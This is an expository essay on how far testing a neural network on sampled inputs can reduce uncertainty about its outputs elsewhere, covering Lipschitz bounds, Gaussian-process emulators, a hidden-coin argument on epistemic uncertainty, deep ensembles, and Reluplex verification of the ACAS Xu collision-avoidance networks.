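# Whether denser testing can reduce uncertainty about neural network behaviour beyond sampled inputs

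## What tests can say about inputs nobody tried

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the network is a fixed rule that turns any input of the right format into an output. Testing a network means running it on some inputs and recording the outputs.

A network's input space is the set of all inputs it can take, and it is nearly always far too large to test in full. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^1888 different forms if each pixel has 256 shades. A tester who runs a million of them knows the network's outputs for those million and can only infer the rest. Companies and regulators rely on that inference whenever they approve a network based on its test results. Running more tests is a common response to doubt, but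 how much it helps depends on what the doubt is about.

The software around a language model picks words partly at random, so the model can answer the same prompt in two ways and look as if it is not a fixed function. *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) deals with the same difficulty in scientific simulations by counting the random number seed as one more input, which makes the program deterministic again.

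Whether denser testing reduces uncertainty depends on how well it helps a tester estimate a network's outputs, which is a separate matter from whether those outputs are accurate. Suppose a network is trained on the measured stopping distances of cars at speeds up to 100 km/h. Training fits the network to those measurements. A tester who then runs the network at 20, 40 and 60 km/h and draws a curve through the results is fitting that curve to the network's outputs, and it may be wrong at speeds the tester hasn't tried. At 150 km/h, far from any training data, the network's prediction may be badly off, but the tester can find out exactly what it is by running the network once.

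The sampled region is the part of the input space from which the tester draws test inputs. Here, *structural uncertainty* means doubt about how outputs depend on inputs between the tested points in that region. *Inductive uncertainty* means doubt about whether what the tester found in the region also holds outside it. These terms are not standard, and "structural uncertainty" has an older, different meaning in statistics.

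The split resembles the one between interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them. "Between" is obvious with one input variable, but with several it needs a definition. A common choice is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the known points. *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning* (Chang, Gillette and Maulik, 2024) examines interpolation methods, including one defined only on that hull. However, a point's position is only a rough guide to what kind of input it is, since the pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs lies between them but is not a photograph of anything.

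### A function with a slope limit

Suppose a function f takes one number and returns one number, and its output never changes by more than twice the change in its input, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ 2|x − y| for every pair of inputs x and y. This limit on how fast the function can change is a Lipschitz bound. A tester runs the function at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and predicts its value at every point in between by copying the result of the nearest test. Every point is within 0.5 of a test, so no prediction is off by more than 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the tests are 0.1 apart, every point is within 0.05 of a test, and the error is at most 0.1.

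At either spacing, the test nearest to the input 15 is the one at 10, five units away, so the value at 15 can be anything within 2 × 5 = 10 of the value at 10.

| Spacing of tests | Number of tests | Largest error between 0 and 10 | Uncertainty at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | ±10 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.1 | ±10 |
| 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | ±10 |

The extra tests do not reduce the uncertainty at 15. A straight line from the last test to any value in the ±10 band gives a permitted function that agrees with all 1,001 readings. A single run at 15 removes the uncertainty there and leaves an error of at most 5 anywhere between 10 and 15, but it does this by enlarging the sampled region rather than testing the old region more densely.

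A tester can often do better than copying the nearest test result by using the results on both sides. If the results at 3 and 4 differ by 2, the most the slope limit allows, the function must be a straight line between them, so every value in between is known. If the two results are equal, the value at 3.5 could still be 1 above or below them, so the worst-case error is the same as when copying the nearest result.

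A stronger assumption does improve it. Chang and colleagues give an error bound for straight-line interpolation that applies when the slope itself can change only at a limited rate. With one input, every term in that bound shrinks with the square of the spacing, so tests ten times as dense cut it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. (They also expect the data needed for a fixed accuracy to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which matters a good deal once there are more than a few.)

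### Where the slope limit comes from

The conclusion in the example depends on the slope limit of 2, which did not come from the tests. Suppose all 101 runs return 0. These results fit a function that equals 0 everywhere, but they also fit one that equals 0 except for a spike between 3.4 and 3.5 that is 50 high and 0.01 wide, with sides that have a slope of 10,000. A finer grid would catch that spike but miss a narrower one. Finitely many tests therefore cannot establish a slope limit, though they can refute one if two results differ by more than the limit allows for the distance between their inputs.

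Which uncertainty counts as structural and which as inductive therefore depends on what the tester assumes. A tester who can justifiably assume that the function is a straight line needs only two runs to know its value at 15 as well as at 5. Without any assumptions, the tester knows no more about the value at an untested 3.45 than at 15, however fine the grid, and one can prove in simple cases that some uncertainty remains after any amount of data from inside the region. A limit on the function's slope is an intermediate assumption. It means that each tested value restricts the possible values at nearby inputs, and restricts them less as distance increases.

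Statisticians who study slow computer simulations make a weaker version of the same assumption. They build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. O'Hagan says a good emulator should return the known output with no uncertainty at inputs already run, and give a plausible value with a realistic spread everywhere else. His preferred tool is the Gaussian process, which assigns a normal distribution to the output at each input and treats outputs at nearby inputs as closely related. He demonstrates it on a simple wavy function of one input. With two runs, the emulator's estimate is a straight line with wide bounds. With five, little uncertainty remains between the runs, but it "rapidly increases" outside their range.

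The same demonstration also shows how much the bounds depend on the smoothness assumption. When O'Hagan keeps the same three runs but sets the emulator to assume a rougher function, the bounds become much wider. In practice he estimates the smoothness from the runs themselves, then checks whether the outputs of new runs fall where the emulator predicted. This check is sensible, but new runs inside the sampled region test the smoothness only there, and even there they can miss a narrow spike. O'Hagan grants that many complex programs are not smooth, in some cases because programmers have coded in switches between alternative equations. Training can also produce abrupt changes in a network's output that nobody intended.

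A slope limit for a neural network can also be calculated from its weights. In a simple layered network, you can find the most that each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiply these factors together. The product is a valid Lipschitz bound for the entire input space and requires no tests, but it is often so large that the resulting error bounds have little practical use.

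### Failure rates and guarantees

Much testing estimates how often a network fails, rather than the shape of the function it computes. The tester draws inputs at random from a probability distribution, the test distribution, and counts failures. If 20 out of 1,000 tests fail, the measured failure rate is 2%, and the true rate on that distribution is probably within about 0.9 percentage points of it. The difference between the two rates is the sampling error. Running a hundred times as many tests would make it about ten times smaller.

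Counting failures in this way doesn't require assuming smoothness, but it is inefficient because each run gives no information about nearby inputs. O'Hagan estimates that an emulator typically needs a few hundred runs to reach acceptable accuracy, while random sampling may need hundreds of thousands. The emulator needs fewer runs because it assumes smoothness, so its estimates may be unreliable if that assumption is wrong.

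Sampling error and structural uncertainty are different, but they are easy to confuse because more tests reduce both. A tester could know the failure rate to three decimal places and still have no idea which untested inputs fail.

A precise failure rate on the test distribution does not by itself establish the rate in deployment, where inputs may be distributed differently. Suppose 5% of the inputs in deployment are of a kind that the test distribution never produces, and the network fails on exactly 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 1.9% if it handles all the unfamiliar inputs correctly and 6.9% if it fails on all of them. Running more tests drawn from the same test distribution cannot narrow that range.

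Failure rates are average-case claims about how often something happens on a stated distribution. A worst-case claim is that a behaviour occurs on no input in a stated region. Random tests without a failure are some evidence for a worst-case claim but cannot establish it alone, because one bad input among billions makes it false. *Testing Strategy*, a set of university teaching notes on software, takes the strict position that only running every valid input gives certainty. Its example program has 2^288 possible inputs, an 87-digit number.

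That is too strict if the tester knows something besides the test results. In the earlier example, the function has a slope of at most 2 and the tests are 0.1 apart. If the highest reading is 3, the function cannot exceed 3.1 anywhere between 0 and 10, so 101 runs are enough to establish a bound for infinitely many inputs. This worst-case bound applies to the sampled region and is only as certain as the slope limit.

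### What other fields call these things

Most of these ideas already have names, but the terms don't correspond exactly. In the statistics of computer models, *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) uses "code uncertainty" for doubt about what a program would output at inputs nobody has run. UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* collects Kennedy and O'Hagan's definitions. Code uncertainty is probably the closest established match for a tester's doubt about a network, though it covers both inputs between those already run and inputs outside their range. Kennedy and O'Hagan distinguish it from "model inadequacy", the difference between a simulation and the real process it represents. For the stopping-distance network, model inadequacy would be the difference between its predicted stopping distances and those of real cars.

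Code uncertainty is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. The network's output at an untried input is a definite value that the tester has not seen.

"Structural uncertainty" is the name most likely to mislead, because Hodges (1987) uses it differently in *Uncertainty, Policy Analysis and Statistics*. He divides statistical work into finding or imposing a structure, assessing variation given that structure, and carrying out the techniques. For him, structural uncertainty comes from the choice of structure, and the other two kinds are risk and technical uncertainty. In his sense, doubt about whether the slope limit is really 2 would be structural. In the working sense, structural uncertainty is what remains inside the sampled region after the tester has accepted the slope limit. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), in *A Research Agenda for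 Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, use "model uncertainty" for what looks like much the same idea as Hodges's.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, prefers the term "frame" or "ontological" uncertainty for doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables, categories and class of models. The paper's main claim is that nothing in an analysis's results, including the error bars, reflects what the analysis left out. Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the paper's prose, and credits most of the argument to earlier literature.

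In the one-dimensional example, the error bars at 15 do widen, to ±10, because the tester has assumed that the slope limit also holds there. If the slope beyond 10 reached 50, the true value at 15 could be 250 away from the reading at 10, but the error bars would still be ±10. Inductive uncertainty therefore includes both the part that the tester can quantify under an assumption and the chance that the assumption fails, which the error bars leave out.

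### Why having the weights is not enough

A network's weights determine its output for every input, but a tester who has the weights can still be uncertain about outputs nobody has computed. Kennedy and O'Hagan made the same point about computer programs, arguing that it is unrealistic to treat an output as known before anyone has run the code. *Bayes Linear Analysis for Statistical Modelling with Uncertain Inputs* (2023) explains that when a program is slow, users can run it only a few times, which leaves substantial uncertainty across the input space. A single run of a network usually takes little compute, but there are too many possible inputs to run them all.

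One can reason about the weights without running inputs one at a time, and the slope limit from the layers is a modest example. Fauriat warns that deduction cannot correct a bad frame, since a proof omits whatever its premises omit. This matters less for a network than for a bridge or an economy, because the weights describe the function completely rather than simplifying it, but somebody still has to choose which region and which behaviour to ask about. The deduction may also take a lot of computation. Wolfram points out in *Consequences of models* that one can always run a program to see what it will do, but there may be no shortcut that reduces the computation needed to answer a given question about complex behaviour.

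brainwagon's blog post *Why Understanding Programs is Hard* presents a few lines of Python that scramble the user's input with a hash function, keep the first nine bytes, scramble those again, and print "Drat" if the result begins with the letters a to j in order. According to the post, there is no practical way to tell whether any input makes the program print "Drat", even with the full code available.

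A direct check would try all 2^72 possible nine-byte strings, about 5 × 10^21. One can still estimate the answer from how the program works. If the hash outputs are as good as random, each string has a 1 in 2^80 chance of producing the ten letters, so the chance that at least one string does is about 1 in 256. A million test runs without a "Drat" would hardly change that estimate, since they would cover at most about one in 5 × 10^15 of the strings.

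## A coin whose result shows only outside the sampled region

In the slope-limit example, readings taken between 0 and 10 at least limited the value at 15 to a range. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which no number of results from the sampled region gives any information about what happens outside it.

The case has two input regions, each of which can be a single input. Somebody flips a fair coin once and hides the result, J, which is 0 or 1. In the first region, each label (the output that a learner tries to predict) comes from a fresh coin flip unrelated to J. In the second region, the label is always J. All the data come from the first region, and the task is to predict a label in the second.

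Young measures uncertainty as entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. The maximum is log 2, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms.

Before any data arrive, J is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the uncertainty about the second-region label is log 2. Suppose n labels then arrive from the first region. Any particular sequence of n fair flips has probability 1/2^n, whatever the value of J. Bayes' rule gives:

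P(J = 1 | data) = (½ × 1/2^n) / (½ × 1/2^n + ½ × 1/2^n) = ½

The factor 1/2^n cancels, so the uncertainty stays at log 2 however many labels come from the first region. A single label from the second region equals J, so it moves the probability to 0 or 1 and the uncertainty to zero.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, which here is the average amount by which learning J would reduce uncertainty about the label. Learning J reduces that uncertainty from log 2 to zero, so by this measure all of it is epistemic rather than aleatoric.

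Researchers also commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young quotes an influential 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, which describes it as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". If "data" means further draws from the same source, the uncertainty about J is not epistemic under this definition. It can't be aleatoric either, because learning J removes all of it. The definition therefore contradicts the measure in this example.

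Young resolves this by specifying which data someone can collect. An acquisition class is a set of permitted ways to gather more data, such as any number of further draws from the first region. Each class has a floor, the lowest level to which its data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young calls uncertainty sample-reducible if further draws from the original source can remove it. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty remains at the floor for such draws, and removing it takes data from somewhere else.

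The hidden coin illustrates only mechanism-reducible uncertainty. For the other two kinds, suppose the coin in the first region has an unknown bias and the task is to predict its next flip. More flips would give a better estimate of the bias, but the next result would still depend partly on chance.

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example | Counterpart in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, once the set-up is fixed | The next flip of a coin with known bias | Random choices made while the software runs |
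| Sample-reducible | More draws from the same source | The coin's unknown bias | Structural uncertainty |
| Mechanism-reducible | Data from a different source | The hidden result J | Inductive uncertainty |

The last column extends Young's argument from predicting with training data to testing a finished network. The reasoning carries over to a network whose outputs look like unrelated coin flips across the first region but are J for every input in the second. A tester who runs only first-region inputs is in the same position as Young's learner.

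Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is the part of inductive uncertainty that remains after the tester has learned everything they can from the sampled region. Other inductive uncertainty is sample-reducible, in Young's terms, because tests inside the region can reduce uncertainty about inputs outside it if the tester has an assumption that links the two. The uncertainty about the value at 15 was of this kind, since the straight-line assumption linked that value to the sampled region.

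### When the second region is noisy or rare

Young also considers a second region where labels usually, but not always, match J. Suppose each label there differs from J with probability 0.1. Someone who knew J would still be uncertain about the next label. This aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of a 10% event, about 0.325. The epistemic uncertainty is log 2 − 0.325, or about 0.368, and data from the first region still do not change it.

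Samples from the second region now reduce the uncertainty gradually. Young proves that after k of them the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.6^k, where 0.6 is 2√(0.1 × 0.9), a measure of how much the label distributions for J = 0 and J = 1 overlap. The bound is loose at first, since 0.6 is more than the starting uncertainty of 0.368. Bayes' rule gives an uncertainty of about 0.146 after one sample, 0.083 after two and 0.013 after five. After ten, the bound is below 0.0061.

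This kind of noise matters when the tester wants to know how the network behaves across a whole region, where perhaps nine in ten inputs show the usual behaviour.

The data might also include an occasional draw from the second region. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of landing there, the probability that 100,000 draws all miss the region is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. If the labels there are noiseless, the tester has about a 90% chance of learning nothing about J and a 10% chance of learning it exactly, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 90% of log 2. A million draws would leave about 37% of the uncertainty on average, and five million would leave less than 1%.

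The uncertainty is now sample-reducible in principle, because enough draws from the original source would remove it. Young acknowledges that the contradiction between measure and definition is exact only when the overlap is zero. In practice, a tester with a fixed budget may barely benefit from this. If the noise is 0.1 and the overlap is one in a million, Young's bound for noisy labels implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after about 780,000 draws.

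Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, do similar arithmetic for an input space divided into many cells, each with its own label. If independent fair coins set the labels, no amount of data from other cells helps predict an unseen cell's label better than chance. With M equally likely cells and N draws, the expected error rate is at least ½(1 − 1/M)^N. Getting that down to 1% takes about 3.9 draws per cell, which is manageable for a thousand cells but comes to over four trillion draws if each combination of 40 yes-or-no features is a separate cell.

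### How more data can raise epistemic uncertainty

Young derives an exact formula for how much an extra observation Z reduces epistemic uncertainty about a target label Y, given the existing data D:

reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

The first term is the information Z gives about J. The second is the information Z would give about J to someone who already knew Y. When first-region data contain no information about J, the first term is zero. The second can't be negative, so another first-region observation cannot reduce the epistemic uncertainty and may increase it.

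With the hidden coin, both terms are zero and nothing changes. A different example from Young shows how an increase can happen. Suppose J and Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports only whether they differ. After the report, you could work out Y from J, so the mutual information between them rises from zero to log 2.

The person's total uncertainty about Y is still log 2, but it was all aleatoric before the report and is all epistemic afterwards. Extra information cannot increase total entropy on average, so any average rise in the epistemic part comes with at least as large a fall in the aleatoric part. Young's result therefore does not mean that in-region tests leave a tester knowing less overall.

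Young tests this on smooth random functions, using Gaussian processes. The two hypotheses are identical between −3 and 3 but give the function different amplitudes outside that range. More readings inside the range make each hypothesis's prediction at 4 more precise. The two predictions then overlap less, so finding out which hypothesis is true would reveal more about the function's value there. As the number of readings rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at 4 rose from 0.01154 to 0.01446, a small increase that was consistent across ten repetitions. At 8, where the theory predicts an increase too small to measure, the epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.1155.

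A fall in epistemic uncertainty would show that data from the sampled region contain information about the hidden fact, and Young bases a statistical test on this. Young found no significant fall in any of the ten runs where the data contained no such information, and a significant fall in all ten runs where they did. The test requires a full list of the hypotheses and their probabilities. Young had this list because the problems were synthetic, but someone testing an ordinary network rarely does. Finding no significant fall is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to detect.

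### Disagreement between separately trained networks

If more data from the sampled region cannot remove the uncertainty, a tester would still want to know where it is. A common approach is to train several networks, together called a deep ensemble, on the same data from different random starting weights and see where they disagree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard.

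The method measures how much the outputs depend on chance differences in training. One run is enough to find a network's output, so disagreement is useful mainly for warning that the output may be wrong or for choosing which inputs to examine more closely. Young shows that disagreement can fail as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in two opposite ways.

In one experiment, Young trained groups of eight small networks on many separate versions of the noisy coin problem, each with its own J. The networks received twelve labels from the first region and had to predict one from the second. Since first-region labels contain no information about J, the best prediction is 50:50, and all the networks learned to make it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout. The 50:50 predictions correctly expressed the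 total uncertainty, but the lack of disagreement would lead a user to attribute all of that uncertainty to chance and miss that data from the second region would reduce it.

Disagreement between models can also be too large. Young considers linear models with 60 weights trained on only 20 data points, which leave 40 directions in the space of weights undetermined. Training doesn't change the weights in those directions, so the models keep their initial differences there. Doubling the spread of the starting weights therefore quadruples the variance of the predictions, even with the same data and problem. The variance measured in Young's experiments matched the theoretical value with a median error of 1.9%.

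Jain and Bates (2025) are more positive about ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They show that mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, and their experiments indicate that training randomness accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty. Their theory assumes that the model class contains the truth and that enough data would identify it. The hidden coin violates the second assumption because no amount of first-region data identifies J. The two papers are therefore compatible, and an ensemble that works well inside the sampled region may still fail outside it.

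An experiment on carbon shows this failure in a practical setting. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of arrangements of atoms, using 4,788 arrangements of diamond, graphite and graphene with reference energies from quantum-mechanical calculations. They made four types of ensemble with 100 models each, by resampling the data, switching off random parts of the network, varying the starting weights, and saving snapshots from a single training run. They then stretched and compressed the crystals beyond the range of the training data.

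The spread of the predictions grew at first, though more slowly than the errors. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the errors kept growing. For diamond, most of the reference energies lay outside the one-standard-deviation band. The same overconfidence appeared in a second type of network, where the spread also levelled off in some cases.

Kurniawan and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern. They suspected that the network's internal signals had reached their maximum values, but they found similarly saturated signals close to the training data. Their study covers one element and a few crystal structures, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. It does show that a small spread is ambiguous, because it can occur both near the training data and far from it.

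In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) explain mathematically why the uncertainty reported by some classifiers need not rise as inputs move further from the data. They study networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many pieces and is linear within each. If one feature of the input keeps increasing, the input eventually stays in a single piece, where the raw scores for the classes grow without limit. The final step that converts scores into probabilities then saturates, so the reported uncertainty settles at a fixed level. They prove that, under mild conditions, this also happens in ensembles.

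Networks can also agree too much on ordinary test data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, on eight datasets. Separately trained networks tended to make very similar predictions. On a road-traffic dataset, the ensemble's probabilistic predictions scored worse than a baseline that gave the same average and spread for every road.

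### Is the example contrived?

One objection, which has good textual support, is that "reducible" never meant reducible by more draws from the same source. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible "through additional information". It then discusses what "reducible" means and concludes that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) states that more data are certain to remove the uncertainty only in the limit of infinite data that sufficiently cover the input space. Young's data from the first region do not provide that coverage.

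Young replies that this defence concedes the point, because "reducible by some data" is uninformative until one specifies which data. Young also argues that researchers commonly rely on the narrower meaning in practice, even where they would not defend it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and researchers often validate an uncertainty estimate by checking that it shrinks as they add training examples. *JUCAL* (2026) includes this check, although it avoids saying that "more data" reduces epistemic uncertainty, because recording extra features for each example can increase it. The check is reasonable for sample-reducible uncertainty, but an estimate could pass it and still miss the mechanism-reducible part.

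Young's contradiction also depends on choosing mutual information as the measure. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, discusses a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two, one predicting 0 and the other predicting 1, as in Young's second region. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under measures based on disagreement between the possibilities, but near zero under measures based on how many remain. The tester has the same practical problem under either kind of measure, because the probability of J = 1 is one half and only data from the second region can change it.

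The other complaint is that real networks do not behave like hidden coins. The example looks artificial in two ways. First, no data come from the second region, although the overlap calculation shows that a small chance of reaching it makes little difference on a limited budget. Second, behaviour in the first region is completely unrelated to J. A real network uses many of the same weights for all its inputs, so its behaviour on one kind of input is often some evidence about another.

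How much evidence tests provide about behaviour outside the sampled region depends partly on the network's structure. Patel and Soltanalian trained two types of network, using only eight-point graphs, to judge whether a path connects two points in a graph. A plain network's accuracy fell from 97.8% on eight-point graphs to 73.1% on 24-point graphs. The accuracy of a network designed to pass information along the graph's connections fell only from about 100% to 95.5%. A standard search algorithm made no errors at any size. Accuracy on eight-point graphs was nearly the same for all three, so it would not have been enough to predict the difference at 24 points.

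Young's example therefore proves that such uncertainty is possible, but not that it is common. Networks with hidden conditional behaviour exist, and some were deliberately built to have it, but how often it arises by accident is an empirical question.

### Choosing where to look

Young's learner receives whatever data the source provides. A tester can usually choose the inputs, and one well-chosen run is enough to reveal the hidden coin's result. This advantage depends on knowing that the second region exists and how to produce an input from it.

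Young's formula for the value of an observation can help a tester choose between candidate inputs. It scores each input by the information it gives about J, minus the information that would remain if the tester already knew the target label. But the tester first has to list the possible hidden facts and how each would affect the outputs, so the formula can't help find tests for possibilities missing from that list.

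Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, all normally off, and turning on one particular input moves the network into the second region. If the change in behaviour is easy to recognise, a tester who turns on one input at a time will find the right one in at most 20 runs. If the change instead requires one exact combination of all 20 settings, there are 1,048,576 combinations to try. Adaptive search, in which earlier results decide which inputs to try next, won't help if a combination with 19 correct settings produces the same output as one with none.

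## A collision-avoidance network with five inputs

A tester can list every combination of 20 on/off inputs, but most networks take inputs that vary continuously. One of the most heavily studied examples, ACAS Xu, has only five such inputs. It is an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks, which took up less than 3 megabytes in total.

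*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

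These networks became a standard test case for verification because they are small but come from a realistic task. Their inputs also have physical meanings, so people can write down what the output should be in a given situation. It is much harder to write down which combinations of pixel values show a stop sign.

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults. If each encounter supplied one test of a single network, 1.5 million tests would fill a grid with only about 17 values for each of the five inputs. An encounter actually involves a series of decisions, so it supplies more than one test, but successive tests have similar inputs.

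### How many tests fill a grid

If each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and that range is divided into intervals 0.01 wide, testing the middle of each interval gives 100 values per input. A full grid needs every combination of these values.

| Number of inputs | Tests in the grid | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
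| 10 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years |
| 784 (a 28-by-28 image) | 10^1568 | more than 10^1554 years |

A grid of this spacing is therefore practical for ACAS Xu, and testing all 45 networks would take about five days. A grid ten times finer would need 10^15 tests per network, which would take about 32 years. Richard Bellman encountered the same growth in optimisation problems and called it the curse of dimensionality.

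Even when a function's slope is limited, the number of tests needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a function has d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output changes by at most L times the largest change in any one input. A grid with m evenly spaced values per input can place every point within 1/(2m) of a test, so using the nearest test result as the prediction gives an error of at most L/(2m). Guaranteeing an error no larger than ε this way therefore takes about (L/(2ε))^d tests.

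No other arrangement of tests can improve on this in the worst case. If the input space is divided into m^d equal cells, fewer than m^d tests will leave at least one cell untested. If every test returns 0, the function could be 0 everywhere outside that cell and either rise to L/(2m) or fall to −L/(2m) at its centre without breaking the slope limit. Any prediction for the centre is wrong by at least L/(2m) in one of those cases. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because every result is 0 in both cases.

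A limit on how fast the slope changes would roughly halve the exponent, but ReLU networks do not meet this condition because their slope can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. The count also falls if only a few combinations of the inputs matter. Chang and colleagues compress an image of an aerofoil's cross-section into a few numbers, then use those numbers to predict its lift-to-drag ratio. A grid over those numbers might be manageable, but it would cover only the images that the compression can represent.

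As in one dimension, a grid of tests proves nothing about the points between them without a limit on the network's slope. If the slope is at most L and the grid spacing is 0.01, each ACAS Xu score can differ by at most 0.005L from its value at the nearest test. The advisory is therefore the same throughout a cell if the best score at its test beats every other by more than 0.01L. Near the border between two advisories their scores are almost equal, so this check fails in some cells however fine the grid is.

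Whether this is useful depends on the size of L. ACAS Xu networks have seven layers of weights. If each layer could multiply a difference between inputs by 5, the layer-by-layer calculation would give L = 5^7 = 78,125, and the best score would have to lead by more than 781 to settle a cell.

### Checking every input at once

Formal verification analyses the weights instead of running the network on sampled inputs. It relies on each ReLU unit being either on, when it passes a positive signal through, or off, when it outputs zero. Once you fix the state of every unit, the network reduces to a set of linear equations.

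One way to give this to a solver is to write x for the signal entering a unit, y for the signal leaving it, and b for its state, with 1 for on and 0 for off. If M is larger than any signal in the network, these conditions describe the unit:

y ≥ 0, y ≤ Mb, x ≤ Mb, −M(1 − b) ≤ x − y ≤ M(1 − b)

With b = 1, the last condition forces y to equal x. With b = 0, the second forces y to be zero and the third stops x from being positive. The tester adds linear conditions for the region and for a violation of the property, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies all the conditions. Any input it finds is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

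The narrow spike that a grid missed in the slope-limit example shows how this differs from sampling. Three ReLU units are enough to produce it:

f(x) = 10,000 × [ReLU(x − 3.445) − 2 ReLU(x − 3.45) + ReLU(x − 3.455)]

Tests spaced 0.1 apart all return 0. Suppose the property to check is that f never exceeds 1 between 0 and 10. The three units switch on in order as x increases, so only four of their eight on/off combinations can occur. With all three off, the output is 0. With only the first on, the output is 10,000 × (x − 3.445), which exceeds 1 once x passes 3.4451. The solver can return any such input as a counterexample. In exact arithmetic, a narrower spike would be no harder to find, because the solver checks combinations of unit states rather than individual inputs.

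This method also faces exponential growth, because the number of on/off combinations doubles with each added unit. An ACAS Xu network has 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues also prove that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Their algorithm, Reluplex, is designed to avoid most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear conditions. Reluplex starts with a trial solution that may break some of the conditions, repairs these one by one, and splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repeated repairs have failed. It also calculates the range of signals that each unit can receive from inputs in the chosen region. A unit whose range is entirely positive must be on, so it never needs splitting. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, these ranges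 often determined the states of all the others.

The shortcuts made a large difference. On eight simple properties with a four-hour limit, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### The 2017 results

Katz and colleagues then checked ten more demanding properties. The times below are totals across the networks for which the solver reached an answer.

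| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the output is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 hours |
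| The same, if the intruder is moving away more slowly than the aircraft behind it | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the output is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
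| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the output is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| A nearby intruder changes a previous "weak right" to "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| A second check that a distant intruder gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

The solver found the clearest fault when checking the eighth property. It returned an input for which the network's advisory disagreed with the lookup table that the network was supposed to replace. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. The result shows that the method can find real faults, but verification was not needed to find this one.

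Verification was not obviously faster than testing a grid. The first property alone took 110 hours, almost as long as the five days needed to run a grid over all 45 networks at a million runs per second. The grid would have given a rough picture of every advisory, with gaps between the points, whereas Reluplex checked one narrow property without gaps for 41 of the networks.

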